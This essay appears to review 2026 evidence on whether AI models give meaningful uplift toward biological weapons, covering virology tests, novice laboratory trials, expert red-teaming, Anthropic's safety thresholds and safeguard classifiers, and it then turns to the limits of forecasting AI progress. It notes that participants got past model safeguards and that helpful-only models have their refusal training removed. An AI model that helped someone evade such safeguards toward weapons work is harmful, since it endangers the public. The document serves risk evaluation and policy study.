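The wording of CB-2 changed during 2026. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview defined it as significant help to teams, such as those with moderate resources and expert backing, in making weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that many models already met a very literal reading of this definition, because they make almost any team more productive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers all its models, lists an updated threshold for new weapons. The new wording is closer to what the company says it originally meant, but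 harder to meet than a literal reading of the old one. Saying that a model is below CB-2 therefore means something slightly different in November than it did in April.

### Tests of the model alone

The easiest evidence to gather comes from having the model answer questions by itself. The best-known set of questions, the Virology Capabilities Test, is about solving problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. A blind guess would be right about one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. Expert virologists average 22%. In 2025 one leading model did better than 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

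Low scores on such tests were reassuring, because a model that can't solve a problem can't teach anyone else to solve it. High scores are harder to interpret. They show that the model can correctly answer well-written questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

The scores are also of little use for comparing recent models. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. The company also plans to retire a test on evading the checks made by firms that sell DNA, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality.

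As part of elicitation, testers usually run at least some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. The resulting scores therefore measure what the model could do without safeguards.

### Novices at a computer

Early trials with people either found little sign of uplift or could not have measured it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. No group worked without AI, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then randomly assigned 45 people to teams that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Judges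 did not score the plans from the teams with AI significantly higher.

Later models helped much more, at least on written tests and programming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, usually did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

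On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10% and 41%. With AI, they beat the average expert score on both tests, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The study's main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues report that adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The second rate is about three and a half times the first, which is still a large gain.

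On many of the tests, the models alone did better than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. People who relied more on the models' suggestions tended to do better. A trial with people can therefore understate how much a model helps someone who simply follows its suggestions.

The only task set on which AI gave novices no gain was a long virology exercise, where they scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because everyone had received the scientific paper the exercise was based on, which left less for AI to find. If so, much of the uplift in some tasks comes from locating the right information.

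Participants were also overconfident. When novices with AI were completely sure of an answer, it was correct about 45% of the time. A confident mistake can waste weeks in a laboratory, whereas on a written test it loses only one mark.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gains would carry over to practical work. From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a laboratory in Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of that process.

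The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models without their usual safety filters. Most of these models were from the same generation as those Zhang and colleagues used. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making it about 2.6 times as high.

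So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against the enormous uplift some people feared from 2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate uplift.

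Other measurements favoured AI. These are the results for cell culture, the core task that the most people completed, next to the main result:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, those who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% |

If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in AI's favour as large as the one in the second row about 6% of the time. The gap in the third row is statistically significant, but it is calculated without the people who dropped out, and having AI may have affected who stayed. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

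Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution. When they split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. These steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because someone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. A few persistent people can therefore put their group ahead on many steps.

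Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch a technique instead of reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### How much bad advice explains

Many people took the trial to confirm that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing something by hand. A reanalysis that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio carried out with RAND suggests that bad advice from the models was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) examines the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the core task of assembling DNA.

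Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Sixty of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as though about four in five of those who chose correctly had then failed at the practical work.

But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count.

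If the other 31 had had a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more people would have completed this task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who could not spot a bad plan may also have been less careful in the laboratory. They would still have needed to complete the other two core tasks. So errors in the models' advice can account for part of the disappointing result, but the reanalysis doesn't establish how much.

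In this trial the models often failed at the computer too, which undermines the explanation that AI helps at a computer and fails in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants well-written questions with definite answers, whereas the people in the laboratory had to work out for themselves what to ask.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but checking new models against old questions again tests the model alone, and such tests had overstated how useful the 2025 models would turn out to be.

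### Two forecasting errors

Forecasters of these results made two large mistakes, in opposite directions. One was to expect AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought it would happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had done it by April 2025, so it had already happened or was only months away when they made their forecasts.

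For the second set of forecasts, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial before anyone had announced it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
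|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated the model on the written test, as other forecasts have underestimated benchmark scores. In the trial, they mostly misjudged people. They overestimated the novices even without AI, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated them most, perhaps because experts forget how hard a routine procedure is for a beginner. If forecasters had responded to the first error by expecting more from AI in every forecast, their predictions for the trial would have been even less accurate.

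Forecasters were less clearly wrong about uplift than about success rates. Their overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is well above the trial's central estimates but inside its 95% intervals. The virologists gave the worst forecasts of the success rates, but they may have best predicted how much AI would change them. Their medians imply a factor of 1.33, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task.

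Both surveys also covered real epidemics. In the earlier one, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match the top virologists on the test. Since AI had already met that condition, a reader might conclude that the experts' real estimate should be 1.5%.

The later survey is a reason for doubt. Its participants made their forecasts after o3's result was public, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. They were not the same people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have heard of the result. But the experts in the earlier survey, who were asked to imagine an AI that could beat virologists on a test, may also have pictured one far more useful in practice than o3. If so, their estimate may not apply to o3.

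When the forecasters learned the result of the trial, their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They were then asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose only to 0.7%, presumably because an attack requires much more than the trial tested. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, for example, which the trial supplied.

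Before the reanalysis came out, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both figures may again be too low if better advice alone would have helped many more people through the DNA task.

### Trained biologists

Novices may not be the people AI helps most, because someone who already knows biology can recognise bad advice. Evidence on how much AI helps trained biologists comes mainly from developers' own system cards, and it covers plans and advice rather than laboratory work.

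For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

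Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs to construct such scenarios with the model's help. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas the specialists produced largely feasible ones. In a separate trial on writing a protocol for a difficult virus, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card. The newer model was more helpful, but four critical errors would still be enough to ruin the work.

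For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, using a defensive problem. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other teams, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

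This is the strongest sign in the card that a model can replace scarce expertise, but it comes from only five teams, all of which used the model, so there was no comparison group. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people are poor judges of what they could have done otherwise, as the novices' changing opinions in the laboratory trial suggest. The specialists also noticed a technical conflict, which the model had not flagged, between parts of a plan. A single overlooked problem of that kind could make an attack fail.

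An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how much the determination depends on a few people's opinions. It notes that perhaps fewer than ten experts took part, and only three of them assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0.

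According to the review, Anthropic also may not have gotten the model's best performance on one automated test, in which models compete with human specialists at designing RNA. The specialists could spend two to three hours on it, worth several hundred dollars at typical salaries, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the test understates the risk. Anthropic also did not report that any independent group had checked its biological findings, though outside groups checked its findings on some other risks.

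### Existing means and safeguards

Trials usually compare AI with the internet alone. This is a sensible way to measure what AI in general adds, but it does not show what a new model adds for someone who already has an older one. Anthropic stated in April that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker, so its figures also reflect several years of progress.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor has the opposite drawback. Suppose each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. No single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance of success by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Assessors need both comparisons because the decision to release a model depends on the risk it adds, and society has to prepare for the total risk.

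Potential harm is even harder to measure when safeguards are taken into account. Anthropic isn't sure whether its recent models have crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it treats them as if they have, so it runs classifiers, filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous help. It also pays people to find ways around them. With these measures in place, it considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

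The evidence on how well safeguards work is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication that they had trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and developers have introduced stronger filters since. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that safeguards work just because they exist.

Safeguards also have to be switched on to work. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report and lowered its assessment from February. The number of exchanges doesn't show how many were dangerous, but the episode shows that an estimate of how well safeguards work has to include the chance of ordinary mistakes.

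Filters that are too strict hold up useful research. In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to cut false alarms, but continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company now offers one model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Both have the same capabilities, so any difference in risk comes from the safeguards and from who has access.

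Experts think safeguards could make a large difference if they worked across the whole industry. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With protected models and mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline of 0.3%. But the experts assumed leading developers would keep their models' weights private, which would stop people from removing the filters.

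### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and limited by several of the same weaknesses.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results for Mythos 5.2. Participants again had 16 hours to solve two research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report on any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good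 at reviewing research and doing calculations, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement, since an improvement this small probably did not make the model dangerous. But he objects that the numbers rise with each model while Anthropic never makes clear how high they would have to go. He expects that at some point a model will be much more dangerous than the one before, or someone will find a way around the weaknesses that hold current models back. He is not convinced that these tests would reveal this in advance.

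Anthropic has set a threshold for one of its tests. In April it wrote that it would treat a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability. But a threshold that depends on a handful of experts can be met late or by chance, and the tests that use feasibility scores and estimates of time saved have no published threshold.

His worry about a sudden change is also reasonable if judgement is the main obstacle. A model can then save people more and more time for years without making an attack much more likely, because their plans still fail from poor judgement. Once a model can tell good plans from bad ones, all its other help becomes useful at once. The April results point to such an obstacle, because specialists using the model produced largely feasible scenarios, while biologists with PhDs using the same model did not. Testers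 could look for it directly by having a specialist correct only the model's errors of judgement and measuring how much the plans improved.

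## Whether AI's course is too uncertain to forecast

Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. This record lends some support to the view that nobody can forecast AI's course, or at least that governments should ignore anyone who tries. There are four different arguments for this view, and each holds for only some questions about AI.

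### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. In his terms, people face risk when they know the probabilities, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records of many similar cases. One of his examples was a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. Nobody knows which bottles will burst, but the share hardly changes from year to year, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. People face uncertainty when they have no similar cases to count and must rely on judgement.

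People can still put a number on Knight's kind of uncertainty, but the number is less stable. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. For either urn, 50% is a sensible probability that the next ball is red. If someone then draws ten balls from each urn, putting each ball back, and gets eight reds both times, the probability for the first urn is still 50%, but for the second it rises to about 75%, assuming every mix was equally likely to begin with. Probabilities about AI are at best like the one for the second urn.

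Uncertainty is deep when informed people cannot agree on a model of events or on the probabilities to put into it. AI's course seems to fit this definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Predicting discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957 to refute theories, Marxism among them, that claimed to foresee the course of history. Applied to AI, his argument runs:

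1. AI's course depends on what researchers will discover.
2. Nobody can know a discovery before someone has made it.
3. Therefore nobody can predict AI's course.

Popper defended the second premise on logical grounds. He argued that anyone who could state a future theory now, along with the reasons for believing it, would already have discovered it. He thought the same was true of calculating machines, so asking an AI system for the forecast wouldn't help.

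People can forecast that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution, so the conclusion doesn't follow, even though the premises are hard to deny. Suppose researchers have made an important improvement about once a year, at irregular intervals. If that rate continues, the chance of at least one more in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%, whatever the improvement turns out to be. Similarly, the trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to AI's combined benchmark scores held up through the arrival of reasoning models.

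Sometimes a forecaster can even sketch what the discoveries will look like without knowing how to make them. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), he correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" as they reasoned, and then to act as agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to take about 5 × 10^25 operations, which Nardo counts as correct.

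Popper's argument still holds when the rate of discovery itself depends on a discovery. For example, the base rate for solving Millennium problems stopped being a useful guide once AI could work on them. The argument also holds for predictions of what will be discovered. In 2024, nobody could have predicted that AI would weaken the signature scheme HAWK, rather than one of its rivals, without already having a good idea of the attack.

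Forecasters can also fail to think of the right possibility. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suspects this is common with AI. He points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worried about advanced AI long before most people did, did not foresee the rise of large language models. New evidence can help forecasters choose among the hypotheses they have considered, but it can't help much if the true one isn't among them.

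### Probabilities of catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the three researchers who now see a growing chasm between checkable and open-ended tasks, made a narrower argument in 2024. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they discuss existential risk, which here means the risk that AI causes human extinction. In outline:

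1. A government may restrict people's freedom because of a probability only if it can justify that probability to reasonable people who doubt it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability only with records of similar events, a sound theory or a good track record.
3. Nobody has any of these for extinction caused by AI.
4. Therefore probabilities of extinction should not guide policy.

Records of similar events are called a reference class. A car insurer has an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of past accidents might change the insurer's estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn much from any of these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

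Forecasts of asteroid risk rest on a sound theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has anything comparable for AI, as the wide disagreement among experts shows. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, a nearly 50-fold range. The middle half of superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%.

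Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing on track records. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score, and conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough. A patient organisation could run that test, but it would show who is good at forecasting coups or bank failures, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting extinction. The lack of a reference class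 therefore remains a problem.

Short forecasting records can mislead too. In Sempere's example, a world has a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. There is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none happens over ten years, in which case the people who said 0% have a better record than those who correctly said 2%.

The first premise is a political principle, and much of the disagreement stems from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, so they discuss why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. That rule is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. A government that doesn't restrict AI also exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

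The essay also makes a forecast of its own, that restricting AI development is not only unnecessary but likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked in the comments how anyone could know that if the probabilities are so unreliable. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, makes a similar objection. She also accuses the pair of calling the risk "negligible", which is a bit unfair, since they only wrote that good policies should help even if it is. But her general point is right, because people who refuse to give a probability still act on one that nobody else can check.

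Her example shows this better than she seems to have intended. One person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and if it happened, he would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Another person starts at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2% if it happened.

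The first person's numbers contradict each other. If there is a 1% chance that his estimate will rise to one in a thousand, it should already be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times what he said. The second person's numbers are consistent, as long as she would lower her estimate to 9.2% if no attack came. If the first person had said only that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

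Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, because these can be checked often enough to show who forecasts well. They argue against using one kind of probability for one purpose, so people who cite them against forecasting in general go further than they do.

### Results that depend on the modeller

Someone might reply that a careful model can replace a reference class. The third argument is directed at such models:

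1. A long-range forecast of AI needs a model, and the evidence doesn't settle which model is right.
2. Reasonable choices of model lead to very different results.
3. Therefore the results tell us more about the modeller than about AI.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, provides much of the evidence for the second premise because it explains how it reaches its forecasts. Its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". The group now gives more weight to coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. It uses this to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for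 coding.

In the simplest version, u is the uplift now, U is the uplift an automated coder would give, and u − 1 doubles every d months. The wait is then

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. The table shows what happens when one of them changes:

| Assumption | Months | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
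| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |

Each change has some support. The figures of 4 and 3.5 months come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may well overrate their own tools. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's own lower bound. The evidence is therefore consistent with a wait of anywhere from about one year to nearly four, so "May 2028" can't be taken seriously as a date. A company planning for 2035 would still learn something from the exercise. But every row depends on the doubling continuing, and if it stalled, the wait could be much longer.

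Even the way people combine uncertain numbers can change a forecast. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, in a contest whose organisers considered 7% to 35% a wide range. Commenters on a forum copy of the paper argued over his use of a geometric mean. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the ordinary average is about 15%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 2%.

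Some disputes about models, such as this choice of mean, have an answer once people agree on what they are calculating. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the chance of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, about 15%. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling the opinions of several people who may each have misjudged the same number.

The usual way to guard against a fragile model is to try several and see if they agree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, did this in November for a more advanced milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating what staff report about their productivity gave mid-2028.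 The group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings, gave February 2027. The three dates fall within about a year and a half of one another.

That agreement is weak evidence, because the methods share assumptions and some data from one company. In August, three ways of forecasting an automated coder gave nearly the same answer, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The group also conceded in its update that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed what it already thought. But less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. The most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

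The figure of 1.7 depends on how people measure progress. It combines METR's central estimate of the total speed-up, 1.9, with its guess that AI caused 80% of the extra growth (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) also reports METR's lowest and highest alternative estimates, which give 1.1 and 2.5 by the same calculation. At the low end, the November forecast would have much less support.

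A forecaster can allow for the chance that the model is wrong. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, got from the model about a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The lower figures follow, for example, from assuming a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong and, if it is, a 20% chance of the milestone by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. For 2035, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

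Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly reply that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so the final figure is a guess. But Halstead published both the model's figures and his own, so readers can see how much of the forecast is guesswork and replace his guess with their own.

### When forecasts and politics change the outcome

The models above leave out laws, wars and public anger. The fourth argument holds that these will matter more and more:

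1. AI's course increasingly depends on what governments, companies and voters decide.
2. Those decisions are hard to predict, and some of them are reactions to forecasts.
3. Therefore AI's course is hard to predict, even for people who understand the technology.

The best evidence for this is Nardo's retrospective review of *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo had expected a large surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps with their own technology, and AI that could shift people's political views. He has since said that he basically missed on propaganda and was probably just wrong about AI shifting political views. AI 2027 predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. According to the August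 update, the scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

Trend lines are useful for forecasting computing power because thousands of people spend years working to increase it. There is no similar trend line for what a president will think of AI next spring or how voters will react to job losses. Nardo also notes that AI 2027, which a team spent months on, is less definite than a post Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021, and thinks this is because politics now matters more.

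This evidence comes mostly from one forecaster, and the line between the two kinds of prediction isn't always clear. For example, Nardo lists AI companies' revenue among the mostly technical successes, though it depends on customers as much as on engineers. Political forecasts can also work over short periods. In December 2021 Metaculus, where Hickman works, asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's probability was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11, while some newspapers were still publishing articles that ruled out an invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. Hickman chose a flattering example, but it shows that a well-informed crowd can sometimes anticipate a political decision weeks ahead.

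Publishing a forecast can change what people do and so alter the outcome, but a forecaster who understands how they will react may still get it right. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 20% if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that cut the real risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% would be wrong because it would reduce the risk to 10%, but a forecast of 13.3% would reduce the risk to 13.3% and be correct. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that an accurate published forecast exists for elections if voters react smoothly to the published figure.

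Governments often act on a forecast only once it reaches some threshold. Suppose a risk is 20% if they do nothing, and they ignore any forecast below 10% but respond to one of 10% or more with drastic action that cuts the risk to 2%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any figure below 10% leaves the risk at 20%, and any figure of 10% or more brings it down to 2%.

One way around this is to make the forecast conditional on what people do. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not agreed on whether they were allowing for a slowdown. If governments do slow AI down, though, nobody will ever be able to check the forecast. Lifland and colleagues would welcome a slowdown, since they published their new dates with a plea to pause or slow frontier development.

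Conditional forecasts are also harder to define for AI than for other dangers. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that we can easily say what an asteroid would do if nobody tried to stop it. But AI companies routinely make their products controllable because customers want that. No clear line separates normal development from deliberate precaution, so two people who forecast the risk "without extra safety work" may be imagining quite different scenarios.

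### What follows from not knowing

People sometimes conclude that because nobody knows whether something will happen, it probably won't. In 2024 a journalist criticised both sides of the argument about language models for overconfidence, in an article that Portside reposted as *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had extended a graph to predict AI that could do any remote worker's job within a few years. His graph placed an automated AI researcher six factors of ten above GPT-4, and the journalist asked why it should be six rather than five, seven or ten. If the quantity on the graph grew tenfold every year, choosing ten instead of five would make the predicted date five years later.

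The article was equally critical of sceptics, who had repeatedly said that language models would never do certain things, only for someone to get a model to do them soon afterwards. If we don't know which problems larger models will solve, we can't confidently say where AI's abilities will stop or when it will reach human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky said at the time that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible because "we are too ignorant to rule it out". That reasoning doesn't make it likely, because a high probability needs evidence too.

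A single headline date can also make forecasters seem much more confident than they are. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A year with a probability of only 15% can be the most likely one if every other year has a lower probability.

### The current spread of dates

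The latest forecasts are more than two decades apart:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
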